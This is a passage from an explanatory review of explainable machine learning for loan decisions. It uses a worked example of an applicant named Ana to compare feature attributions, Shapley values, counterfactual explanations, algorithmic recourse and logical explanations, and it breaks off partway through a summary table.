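Some later researchers have tried to avoid such results by dropping one of the assumptions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness is too restrictive. They start with models that output 1 inside a certain region and 0 elsewhere, which are so simple that the right attribution seems obvious, and use these to build attributions for complex models. In one version, a feature's number is the model's average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the others vary over their whole range. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover this method, but the method still doesn't show how changing a feature would change the output. For models A and B, it would give Ana's income the same number, 40, because it uses each model's output only at her actual income.

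Correlated features cause a separate difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and tax paid carry almost the same information. One good model may rely mainly on income and another, equally good, mainly on tax. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change order from one to the other, so it is not stable, and a ranking that calls the two features a tie is not complete. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar result for very simple functions and suggests giving a single number to a group of correlated features. This seems the most promising approach for lenders, since an applicant hardly needs to know how much the model relied on her income and how much on her tax bill.

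### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen conflicting results. They were concerned when the top features differed between methods, when the same features appeared in a different order, or when a feature counted for the prediction under one method and against it under another. Differences in the numbers alone did not concern them, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

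Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several models. For a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has twenty features. For a program that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top words.

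Some of this disagreement follows a pattern. Two methods based on the model's slope at the case agreed well with each other, as did two methods that also account for the case's distance from a reference, one of them Integrated Gradients. The slope methods disagreed strongly with the reference methods. Ana's loan shows why. The slope is −1 because borrowing more lowers the score, and the contribution is +5 because she borrowed less than the reference applicant. Both numbers are right, although a data scientist would count their opposite signs as a contradiction.

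*Null importance* (2026) reports an example from tumour classification. Integrated Gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probabilities switched rapidly between zero and one as its level changed. A statistical test found no evidence that the protein added information about the tumour type beyond the other features. A researcher looking for tipping points in the model needs the first result, while one looking for a unique marker of the disease needs the second. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct before choosing the assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions alongside the importance scores.

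In practice, people choose between explanations less systematically. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations, the participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared. Many said that its theory was better or its paper more recent, that the result matched their intuition, or that people normally use it for tables. Of the 14 participants who described how they handled disagreements in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two measured how faithful each explanation was. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is especially risky, since it would have hidden the fault that LIME exposed in the program for sorting religious messages.

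*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This may produce simpler models that are easier to explain. But agreement alone is weak evidence. SHAP and Integrated Gradients would both give Ana's income −10 under models A and B, and she could not tell from either number whether a raise would help.

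## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation would settle Ana's question about a raise, because it names an income at which the bank would have approved her. With the same loan and payment record, that income is 59, which gives 30 + 59 − 15 − 24 = 50, exactly the threshold. Some other changes would also have been enough, and some would not:

| Change to Ana's application | Score | Decision |
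|---|---|---|
| Income of 59 | 50 | approved |
| No missed payments | 55 | approved |
| Income of 49 and a loan of 5 | 50 | approved |
| Income of 43 and one missed payment | 50 | approved |
| One missed payment | 47 | refused |
| Loan of 1 | 45 | refused |

A smaller loan never gets her approved by itself, since even a loan of nothing would leave her score at 46.

### The case for counterfactuals

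Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made the best-known case for this type of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They argued that people who receive an automated decision may want to understand it, contest it or get a different result next time, and that they can do all of this without seeing inside the model. If Ana learns that a clean payment record would have got her the loan, she knows her record was enough to get the application refused. If the record is wrong, she can contest the refusal knowing that a correction would reverse it, which she could not have learned from a plain list of factors. And if she expects a raise to 60, she knows it is worth applying again.

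To show how little a counterfactual requires of the reader, Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network with 941 internal weights. A counterfactual for this network fits in one sentence and reveals little that a company would want to keep secret. Wachter and colleagues also want companies to explain favourable decisions this way. The reference applicant, for example, could learn that he would not have got the loan if he had missed a second payment.

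They also compared counterfactuals with simple local models like those LIME produces. For a curve with a single input, they asked which input would bring the score down to −10. A straight line fitted at the starting point reached −10 at an input of −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. The counterfactual search found an input of 2.15, which does give the desired score, because the search tests its candidates on the model itself.

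Wachter and colleagues called counterfactuals a minimal form of explanation. They said that counterfactuals alone are unsuitable for anyone who needs to know how a system works, and that they cannot replace statistics for judging whether a model treats groups fairly.

### Finding the smallest change

Ana could also have got the loan with an income of 200, but this would be a useless thing to tell her. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for an application x′ that gets the wanted output y′ and stays as close as possible to the real application x:

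> minimise over x′, while raising λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and d is the distance between the two applications. The squared term penalizes missing the wanted output, which for Ana would be a score of 50, and λ sets how much that penalty matters. The program finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target. It repeats the search from several random starting points, and the different solutions can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

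Distance requires a common scale for thousands of dollars and missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest this one:

> d(x, x′) = sum over features k of: |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people differ on a feature. If five customers earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90, the median is 50, the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 40, and the median of those distances is 10. A change of 10 in income therefore counts as one unit. Adding up absolute differences, rather than their squares, tends to produce counterfactuals that leave most features unchanged, so they are short enough to read.

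The scale can determine which change is smallest. Suppose two banks use the formula that led to Ana's refusal but have different customers. At bank P, incomes vary widely, so the MAD is 10 for income, 5 for the loan and 1 for missed payments. At bank Q, incomes vary less and payment records vary more, so the corresponding MADs are 5, 5 and 2.

| Change | Distance at bank P | Distance at bank Q |
|---|---|---|
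| Income of 59 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| No missed payments | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Income of 49 and a loan of 5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Income of 43 and one missed payment | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Bank P would tell Ana about her income and bank Q would tell her about her missed payments, even though both banks would make the same decision about every application.

Wachter and colleagues showed the same effect on real data. Their network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, and they asked what would have made each prediction exactly average. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With unscaled squared distance, the closest counterfactual had an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Exam scores covered a much wider range than grades, so the program treated a large change in grades as small. Scaling each feature by its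 standard deviation gave a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. The MAD formula gave 3.7 and 32.4, so only the exam score had to change.

The MAD formula gives sensible answers here, but Barocas and colleagues object that how much customers vary has little to do with how hard a change is for any of them. With one lender's data, the formula might treat a year in a job as equal to 5,000 dollars of income, and with a competitor's, 10,000. A better scale would measure the money, effort or time a change takes, but these differ from person to person, and a lender does not know them. Wachter and colleagues could accept this objection, because they offered their formula only as a first choice to refine for each use. Still, whoever sets the scale partly decides which change counts as the smallest.

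### Sets of features that reverse a decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features instead of a set of new values. They replace the person's values for those features with reference values, such as the average in the population. A set E explains the decision C about an application I if it meets both of these conditions:

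> C(I with all of E at reference values) ≠ C(I)
>
> C(I with only some of E at reference values) = C(I), whichever ones we choose

The second line makes the set irreducible, which means that it contains no feature that one could leave out.

For Ana, we can substitute the reference applicant's values. Changing only her income to his 50 would raise her score to 41, and changing only her number of missed payments to his one would raise it to 47. Changing both would raise it to 57 and reverse the refusal, so the explanation is "income and missed payments". No other irreducible set reverses the refusal.

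This is consistent with the earlier finding that a higher income alone would have been enough, because that income was 59 and the reference value is only 50. Ana learns from the set of features which of her disadvantages, compared with an ordinary applicant, together led to the loan being refused, and she learns from the smallest change how far she was from approval.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use their definition to argue that importance weights are badly suited to explaining decisions. One reason is that a feature can have a large effect on the score and none on the decision. They imagine a system with three yes-or-no features, A, B and C. All three are present, so each equals 1, and the reference value of each is 0:

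> score = A + B + 10 × A × C + 10 × B × C, and the decision is yes if the score is at least 1

The score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. C has the largest value but cannot change the decision, because the score is already at least 1 without C if A or B is present, and C adds nothing if both are absent. The only set that explains the yes decision is A and B together.

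One can fix this by calculating Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. A and B then get 0.5 each and C gets 0. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues also argue that such weights don't show how the features affect the decision. A and B would still get 0.5 each if the decision were yes only when both were present. Removing either of them would then reverse the decision, while in the original system one has to remove both. In another of their examples, removing a feature would reverse the decision, but its weight is zero because its effects cancel out in the average.

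They found the same problem in records from Lending Club, an American platform for loans between individuals. They trained a model to predict default and simulated a lender that refused anyone whose estimated risk was above 23 per cent. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and the income to change. Each had a weight of 0.5, and setting either to its average would have led to approval. When they lowered the risk limit by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes to be approved, but each weight was still 0.5.

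This argument is strong if the reader wants to know what would reverse a decision. It matters less to a developer looking for faults in how a model scores people. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of importance methods did not have decisions in mind.

Their own definition shares a weakness with those methods in that its explanations depend on the reference values. One Lending Club applicant had asked for 28,000 dollars, 16,122 more than average. With averages as the reference values, the size of the loan was enough to explain the refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then used values typical of approved applicants who were similar in other respects. The loan was now only 123 dollars above its reference value, and the sole explanation was an income 32,568 dollars lower than expected. They interpret this as a sign that similar people often borrow such amounts.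 But they predicted the typical loan from features that included the monthly instalment, and all the loans in their data had the same interest rate and length. The instalment therefore almost determines the size of the loan, so the loan could hardly have looked unusual.

### Points and regions

An income of 59 with a loan of 15 is a point counterfactual, which describes a single alternative application. It leaves no margin, so the bank would refuse Ana again if her raise took her only to 58.

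A region counterfactual gives a range for each feature instead. With her three missed payments unchanged, the bank would approve Ana for any income from 64 to 80 combined with any loan from 5 to 20. Only the least favourable combination needs checking, the lowest income with the largest loan, which scores 30 + 64 − 20 − 24 = 50. Finding the worst case is harder for a complex model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a framework that computes regions by robust optimisation, a family of methods for finding solutions that hold even in the worst case. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) credit Maragno and colleagues with the idea of giving people such regions, and suggest that ranges may give people more freedom in how to respond.

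The region leaves out some applications that the bank would approve. Ana could get her 15,000 dollar loan with an income of 59,000 dollars, but a region that started at that income could not include larger loans. To cover a wider range of loans, the region has to start at a higher income, so that the bank would approve her for any of them.

Upper limits matter too, though not for this bank, which would also approve incomes above 80. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed five or more. An applicant told that three years would have been enough might wait until five to be safe, and so hurt her chances. If the explanation gave the range of two to four years, she would know not to wait that long.

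### Who chooses the counterfactual

Ana's table lists four of the many changes that would have got her the loan. One refused Lending Club applicant had 15 irreducible sets, meaning sets of changes that would each have reversed the decision and included no unnecessary change. A lender that shows only one counterfactual can choose one that suits its own interests.

Ben, Ana's neighbour, scored 47 because of the 5-point deduction for his district. The bank could tell him that he would have got the loan at an address outside the flagged districts. It could also tell him that he would have got it with an income of 55 instead of 52. Both statements are true, but only the one about his address reveals the district rule.

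The law-school network shows the same danger with race. For the two black students in their examples, Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals in which the student had a higher exam score and was white. None of the counterfactuals for the white students changed their race. The researchers conclude that a counterfactual that changes a protected characteristic is evidence that the decision depended on it, but the lack of such a change is not evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant.

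Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders also set interest rates, so a counterfactual has to target a particular rate. A lender could tell a careful borrower how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning what it would take to get a cheap one, and she might conclude that no better rate was available.

Wachter and colleagues address the problem of choice by recommending several different counterfactuals. This helps the applicant, who knows better than the bank which change she could manage. However, Barocas and colleagues warn that enough counterfactuals may reveal the model. For example, if Ana's bank told her that she needed an income of 59,000 dollars with three missed payments, or 43,000 with one, and she knew that both applications just reached the threshold, she could work out from these two counterfactuals that each missed payment raises the income she needs by 8,000 dollars.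 A model with many features and interactions would be much harder to reconstruct, and Wachter and colleagues think that a reasonable limit on the number of counterfactuals would protect trade secrets.

Barocas and colleagues want lenders at least to disclose how they generate their explanations, and suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest when generating them. Disclosure alone would not have told Ben about the district rule, but it would make it harder for the bank to pick a counterfactual that suits it in each case.

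### Changes that are impossible or have side effects

Ana cannot change her past payments, so "If you had missed no payments" is useless as advice unless old missed payments eventually drop off her record. It is still useful to her if the record is wrong. Many counterfactuals do not offer what researchers call recourse, meaning steps that a person can take to obtain a different decision.

One remedy is to rate how hard each change is to make and search for the easiest ones first. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. He gains nothing from learning that a woman would have received no warning. If the search treats changing sex as impossible, it will propose changes to his daily habits instead, even if several are needed. The man then gets advice he can use, but he no longer learns that his sex contributed to the warning.

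Even when a person can make the change a counterfactual describes, the action required may affect other features. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that looks at income and time in the current job. If an applicant waits for a raise, both increase, so she may need a smaller raise than the one in the counterfactual. The best route also depends on how soon she needs the money. If another six months in the job would be enough for approval, it makes little sense to work exhausting hours during those months for a raise of 5,000 dollars.

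Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, take account of such effects by searching for the cheapest action instead of the closest application. Their example is a person with a salary of 75,000 dollars and 25,000 in the bank, and a lender that uses this rule:

> approve if salary + 5 × savings reaches 225,000

The person reaches only 200,000. An ordinary counterfactual would name a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000. But suppose that people in this situation save 30 per cent of their salary, and savings are therefore 0.3 × salary plus an amount that depends on the person. The calculation then goes like this:

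1. Work out the personal amount from the present figures: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Choose an action, such as raising the salary to 85,000.
3. Work out what follows from it. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.
4. Apply the lender's rule: 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

A raise of 10,000 is enough, whereas the ordinary counterfactual called for 25,000. Side effects can also make the advice fail. Karimi and colleagues give the example of farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude. The air is colder there, so the predicted harvest may not improve. They prove that, in general, changing just the features listed in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the full set of feature values it describes only if those features do not influence any others.

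The drawback is that someone has to know what causes what. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that one can learn a causal model from data by assuming that no hidden factor influences several of the features, but that this assumption can be unrealistic. The rule about saving 30 per cent is invented, and a real bank would struggle to establish one that held for each applicant.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that a person checking her data for errors doesn't need one. If the bank has recorded Ana's income incorrectly, correcting it will not alter her payment record. This is a good defence of using ordinary counterfactuals to contest a decision. It doesn't cover their use as advice, and the paper conceded that unexpected links between features could make counterfactuals less useful as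 a guide to future behaviour.

### Advice that expires

Suppose Ana spends two years raising her income to 59. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its model on newer data, and each missed payment now lowers a score by 9 points instead of 8. Her new score is 30 + 59 − 15 − 27 = 47, and the bank refuses her again, although she did what the counterfactual described.

Such failures are common in experiments. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, generated counterfactuals for neural networks and tested them on versions of the same networks altered in eight ways, such as by retraining on a different sample of the data, adding new records or starting the training from different random numbers. On home-equity credit data, counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues remained valid for only 52 per cent of the altered models on average. Yet retraining on a different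 sample reversed only about 5 per cent of predictions across the four datasets. The counterfactuals probably failed so often because the search stops near the threshold, where a small shift can reverse the decision.

Robust methods look for counterfactuals with a margin of safety. One, RobX, makes slightly altered copies of a proposed application and checks that the model gives them consistently high scores. If the proposal fails this check, RobX moves it towards the application of a past applicant who passes. On the credit data, RobX and two other methods produced counterfactuals that stayed valid for 98 to 100 per cent of the altered models, but the changes they proposed were about twice as large. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) found that robust methods also help when one of a person's values is missing. Their median validity was 86 per cent,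 against 71 per cent for other methods.

A method can be robust to one kind of change and not to another. In tests by Kostrzewa and Zięba on the credit data, counterfactuals from the APΔS method stayed valid for 95 per cent of the altered models and required smaller changes to the applicant's details than those of Wachter and colleagues. APΔS offers a probabilistic guarantee against small changes to a model's internal numbers. On breast cancer data, its counterfactuals stayed valid after 94 per cent of such changes, but after only 11 per cent of retrainings from a new random start. A lender that advertises robust advice should therefore state which changes to the model it has tested.

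Even without new data, a lender could have chosen another model that was just as accurate. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for counterfactuals that hold for a whole family of nearly equally good models. In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) tested how much harder it is for applicants to meet this requirement, using 24 simple models of German credit data with similar accuracy. The total change to each applicant's features was limited to a fixed amount. On average, a single model would have approved 92.5 per cent of applicants after some change within that limit. Only 57.2 per cent could make a change after which all 24 models would have approved them. When the limit was two and a half times as high, Jabbari's method found such a change for 99.7 per cent.

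A change that works for every model tested may not work for others. In another of Jabbari's experiments on the German data, the method found changes that worked for all 12 neural networks for 94 per cent of applicants, but only 20 per cent had a change that also worked for all of 50 further networks. Success rates also differed by age when everyone had the same limit. On a different credit dataset, the gap between people under 40 and people aged 40 or over was 36.7 percentage points, and it fell to 19.6 when Jabbari doubled the limit.

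Besides the model, the world can also change. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) note that finishing a degree takes years and reducing debts can take months. They simulated populations whose circumstances followed a trend while the model stayed the same. The stronger the trend was, the more often recommendations failed, even when they came from robust methods that took causes into account. They propose a method that forecasts the applicant's situation when the action will take effect. It did better in their simulations, but it needs a reasonable model of how the population will change.

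Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to select software engineers for interviews. Applicants score higher if they have a master's degree or are often active on GitHub, a website where programmers publish their code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then stops being a sign of skill, so it no longer raises scores once the model is retrained, and the applicants who followed the advice are rejected again. A degree should remain a good sign however many people earn one, because they learn something by earning it. König and colleagues conclude that advice should recommend only actions that change the causes of the outcome, such as learning to program.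 In their experiments, advice from ordinary counterfactuals and from the causal method of Karimi and colleagues often stopped being valid because people followed it, since both methods can recommend any change that alters the prediction. Advice from a method that recommended only real improvements stayed valid in a wide range of settings.

Wachter and colleagues proposed a simpler way to deal with retraining. The company could keep a frozen copy of the model for each applicant, or promise by contract to honour the counterfactual if the person meets its terms within a certain time. Ana could then aim for an income of 59 without worrying that a new model would reject her, whereas a robust method would have protected her by asking for a higher income at the outset. The bank would bear the risk, because it would have to lend to her even if a recession had made people with her record much more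 likely to default. It would also have to lend to anyone who had met the terms by a trick. A short deadline would limit the bank's risk, but it would also rule out the changes that take longest, such as earning a degree.

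## Can one type of explanation be worked out from another?

If Ana's bank has already calculated how much each feature contributed to her score, it would be convenient to derive her counterfactual from those numbers instead of running a separate search. Some researchers see a close link between factor-based and counterfactual explanations because both are about which features caused the decision. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) call them "different means to the same end" in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. Others, such as Fernández-Loría and colleagues, think they answer different questions.

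A reader can't work out from a plain list of factors how much each one mattered or what changes would have altered the decision. Importance-based and counterfactual explanations don't reliably reveal every factor on the list. Ana's address, for example, appears only in the list.

### Sufficient and necessary features

A set of features is sufficient for a decision if keeping those features as they are guarantees the decision, whatever the others are. A feature is necessary if the decision would change without it. To apply this to Ana, we can limit each feature to two values, hers and the reference applicant's. The address then never matters, because no loan is above 25, and the other features give these results:

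| Income | Missed payments | Score with a loan of 15 | Score with a loan of 20 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (Ana) | 3 (Ana) | 31 | 26 | refused |
| 40 (Ana) | 1 | 47 | 42 | refused |
| 50 | 3 (Ana) | 41 | 36 | refused |
| 50 | 1 | 57 | 52 | approved |

Ana's low income guarantees a refusal by itself, and so do her three missed payments. Neither is necessary for the refusal, because the other would still lead to one. Only changing both reverses the decision. The loan contributed +5 to her score, but it never changes the decision because it never moves the score across the threshold.

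### Why a refusal happened and what can reverse it

Logicians call a sufficient set of features an abductive explanation if removing any feature would make it insufficient. It answers the question "why?". They call a set of features a contrastive explanation if changing those features can reverse the decision but changing only some of them cannot. It answers "why not?". Contrastive explanations resemble the irreducible sets of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, except that the features may take any permitted value instead of only a reference value.

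Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that all the contrastive explanations can be worked out from all the abductive ones, and vice versa. Each abductive explanation guarantees the decision, so reversing a refusal requires changing at least one feature from each. The contrastive explanations are the sets of features that do this with no unnecessary features, known as minimal hitting sets. Ana's income and her missed payments each guarantee her refusal, so the only contrastive explanation contains both.

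The result depends on which values we allow. If each feature can take any realistic value, a low income no longer guarantees a refusal, because someone who earns 40 and has missed no payments can borrow 15. But an income of 40 and three missed payments together still do, since they leave at most 46 points even for a loan of nothing. Changing either one enough breaks this guarantee, so the two lists trade places:

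| Values allowed | What guarantees the refusal | What can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's or the reference applicant's | income; missed payments | income and missed payments together |
| Any | income and missed payments together | income; missed payments |

The bank can derive one explanation from the other here, but only if it has every explanation of one kind, calculated over the same range of values. The result also doesn't include how much each feature has to change, so Ana would learn that a higher income could get her the loan but not that she needs 59. The loan amount appears in neither column, even though borrowing 5 instead of 15 would lower the income she needs from 59 to 49.

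A single sufficient set can also leave out a lot. With the two-value limit, "your income guaranteed the refusal" is true, but Ana would not learn from it that her missed payments also guaranteed the refusal. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes this objection in general, and proposes searching for one set that scores well on both sufficiency and necessity, with an adjustable weight for each. For Ana, that set is income and missed payments together. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, instead compute and compare causes for the actual result and the alternative.

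### Shapley values as average sufficiency

Complex models rarely offer neat guarantees, so Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, measure sufficiency and necessity as probabilities:

> sufficiency = share of the cases with the factor that get the result
>
> necessity = share of the cases with the result that have the factor

Ana's case has four features with two possible values each, which makes 16 possible applications. The bank would refuse 12 of them. If all 16 are equally likely, her low income has a sufficiency of 100 per cent, because the bank would refuse all eight applications with it. Its necessity is 67 per cent, because it occurs in eight of the 12 refusals. The bank would refuse 75 per cent of applications for a loan of 15, the same share as for all applications, so the size of the loan makes no difference.

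Watson and colleagues showed that a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the sufficiency of the features already switched to the person's own values. We can check this by starting from the reference applicant, whom the bank approves. If we switch to Ana's income first, the sufficiency for a refusal rises from 0 to 100 per cent. If we have already switched to her missed payments, the sufficiency is already 100 per cent and her income adds nothing. Her income therefore adds one half on average. If we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, the Shapley values for the decision are −1/2 for income, −1/2 for missed payments, and 0 for the loan and the address.

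In the same framework, a counterfactual is the smallest change that is sufficient, with a high enough probability, to reverse the decision. This relates the two types but does not let the bank convert one into the other. Fernández-Loría and colleagues showed with their invented system that two features can each have a Shapley value of one half whether reversing the decision requires changing both or only one.

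### How often the two types agree

Mothilal and colleagues argue that importance methods mostly reflect sufficiency, while counterfactuals reflect necessity. They tested this with programs that search for counterfactuals, using these measures:

> necessity = share of the requested counterfactuals found when only this feature may change
>
> sufficiency = share found when every feature may change − share found when this feature must stay fixed

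Here, unlike in Watson and colleagues' work, a feature is necessary to the extent that changing it alone would change the result. Suppose a program looks for four counterfactuals for each of 200 applicants, 800 in all. If it finds 240 by changing only income, the necessity of income is 30 per cent. If it finds all 800 when any feature may change but only 760 when income must stay fixed, the sufficiency of income is 5 per cent (40 of 800).

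On German credit data, the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest never had a necessity above 50 per cent, and often had one below 30. Their sufficiency was close to zero, because the programs found just as many counterfactuals without changing them. The remaining features, which the programs could change all at once, had a necessity of almost 100 per cent. That comparison is uneven, because 17 features offer many more possible changes than one, but even changing the top three together did not produce counterfactuals for everyone. The ranking was still somewhat informative, because features with higher importance generally had higher necessity.

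Mothilal and colleagues also derived importance scores from counterfactuals, by counting how often each feature changed in them. They generated the counterfactuals with the method of Wachter and colleagues and with DiCE, which looks for counterfactuals that differ from one another. On the German data, the scores from DiCE correlated at less than 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The two features that DiCE changed most often, in 98 per cent of the test cases, were only 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking. Part of the disagreement arises because DiCE's search for variety leads it to change less important features. The scores from the method of Wachter and colleagues agreed moderately with those from LIME and SHAP. On Lending Club data, where the platform's own loan grade dominated the model, all the methods agreed well.

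The methods disagreed more about a model with 222 features that predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit. LIME gave most importance to the patients' complaints, SHAP to demographic features such as race and gender, and DiCE to the medical assessment on arrival. An auditor who saw only LIME's results might conclude that demographic features hardly mattered. But Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP in their experiments. Agreement evidently varies with the model and the method used to generate the counterfactuals, so a bank cannot assume that one type of explanation can replace the other.

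### Irrelevant features with high importance

Some logicians go further and call even exactly calculated Shapley values misleading. They define a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. By the hitting-set theorem, it then also belongs to at least one contrastive explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that a feature should have an importance of zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Ana's loan is irrelevant, but it gets +5 when we divide up her score. It gets zero, as it should under this test, when we divide up the decision.

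Dividing a decision among its features does not always reveal which features are relevant. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree with four yes-or-no features in which the only irrelevant feature has a Shapley value of 0.17, while the three relevant ones have −0.12 each.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. We can recast it as a loan model with these scores:

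| | Owns a home | Does not own a home |
|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| Has no guarantor | 1.5 | −0.5 |

An applicant has a guarantor and owns a home, so she scores 1. The guarantor is enough to guarantee that score, and her home is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 0.75, and the Shapley calculation goes like this:

| Order | Effect of the guarantor | Effect of the home |
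|---|---|---|
| Guarantor first | from 0.75 to 1: +0.25 | stays at 1: 0 |
| Home first | from 1.25 to 1: −0.25 | from 0.75 to 1.25: +0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0 | +0.25 |

All the credit goes to the home, although she would have scored the same without it.

To see how common such problems are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 possible models with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output that is not always the same. In 61.7 per cent of the models, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one in at least one case. Each model has 16 cases, so the rate per case is lower, at about one such misranking for every ten cases. An irrelevant feature ranked first in at least one case in only 1.9 per cent of the models. Models that people have actually built are better evidence. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva found misrankings in 19.7 per cent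 of cases for a published decision tree for making a diagnosis from symptoms, and in about 17 per cent for one for judging whether fruit is ripe.

One reply is that importance and relevance are different measures. The home's +0.25 correctly reflects that homeowners score higher on average in this model. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that if the largest number goes to a feature that can neither keep nor change a result, they cannot see how to interpret such numbers without misleading people. Another proposal is to compare the case with a chosen reference instead of an average over all inputs, but in their first experiments this caused even more misrankings.

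They are right that the +0.25 would mislead an applicant who wants to know what her score depended on. But their conclusion that the whole concept is flawed goes too far, because relevance misses some things too. If the guarantor withdrew, her score would be 1.5 with the home and −0.5 without it, so she has good reason to care about the home.

Létoffé and colleagues now attribute the fault to what the Shapley formula averages rather than to the formula itself. They replace the model's average output with a value based on logical explanations. For example, we could give a set of features 1 if it guarantees the result and 0 otherwise. The guarantor would then get 1 and the home 0. With the two-value limit, Ana's income and missed payments would get 1/2 each and her loan 0. These numbers match the features' relevance, but checking a guarantee over every possible input takes much more computing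 than averaging over a sample.

### Advice that jumps between similar people

Importance scores could perhaps replace counterfactuals if they at least pointed each person towards a change that would help. Many researchers also want the scores to be robust, meaning that two people with nearly the same details should get nearly the same explanation. (The robust counterfactuals discussed earlier instead withstand changes in the model.) Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no scoring method can meet both requirements for every model.

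Suppose a lender has one product for loans of up to 10 and another for loans of 20 or more, and refuses everything in between. The smallest change that would get a loan approved is to borrow less for an applicant who asks for 14.9 and to borrow more for one who asks for 15.1, so two almost identical applicants get opposite advice.

The proof uses the same idea. In its simplest example, the model's output is x². Suppose a person can change x by up to 2 and wants the output to rise by at least 1. If x is below −0.75, only lowering it is enough, and if x is above 0.75, only raising it is. In between, either works. A helpful explanation therefore has to be negative when x is below −0.75 and positive when x is above 0.75. If it changes continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the person no guidance even though either change would work.

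Fokkema and colleagues showed the effect with a program that rejects profile pictures when the person and background are too similar in brightness. One rejected picture would have been accepted with a darker background. LIME, SHAP and two slope-based methods all gave the same importance to every part of the picture, so following their explanations would not have improved the contrast.

The theorem does not apply to every model. If the model is linear, or if any mixture of two acceptable applications is also acceptable, the closest counterfactual changes smoothly from person to person. Ana's bank would meet this condition if it offered no loans above 25. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize useful advice over robustness, and they suggest showing several options. The lender with two products could tell both applicants to ask for at most 10 or at least 20, so the advice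 would no longer change abruptly from one applicant to the other.

### Which type answers which question

The table applies to explanations of a single decision by a model too complex to read directly.

| Question | Factor-based | Importance-based | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the model use? | Answers it if the list is complete and omits unused inputs | Answers it in part; a feature the model uses can get zero | Names only the features in the changes shown |
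| Which feature counted most? | Does not answer it | Answers it for a stated method and comparison | Does not answer it directly |
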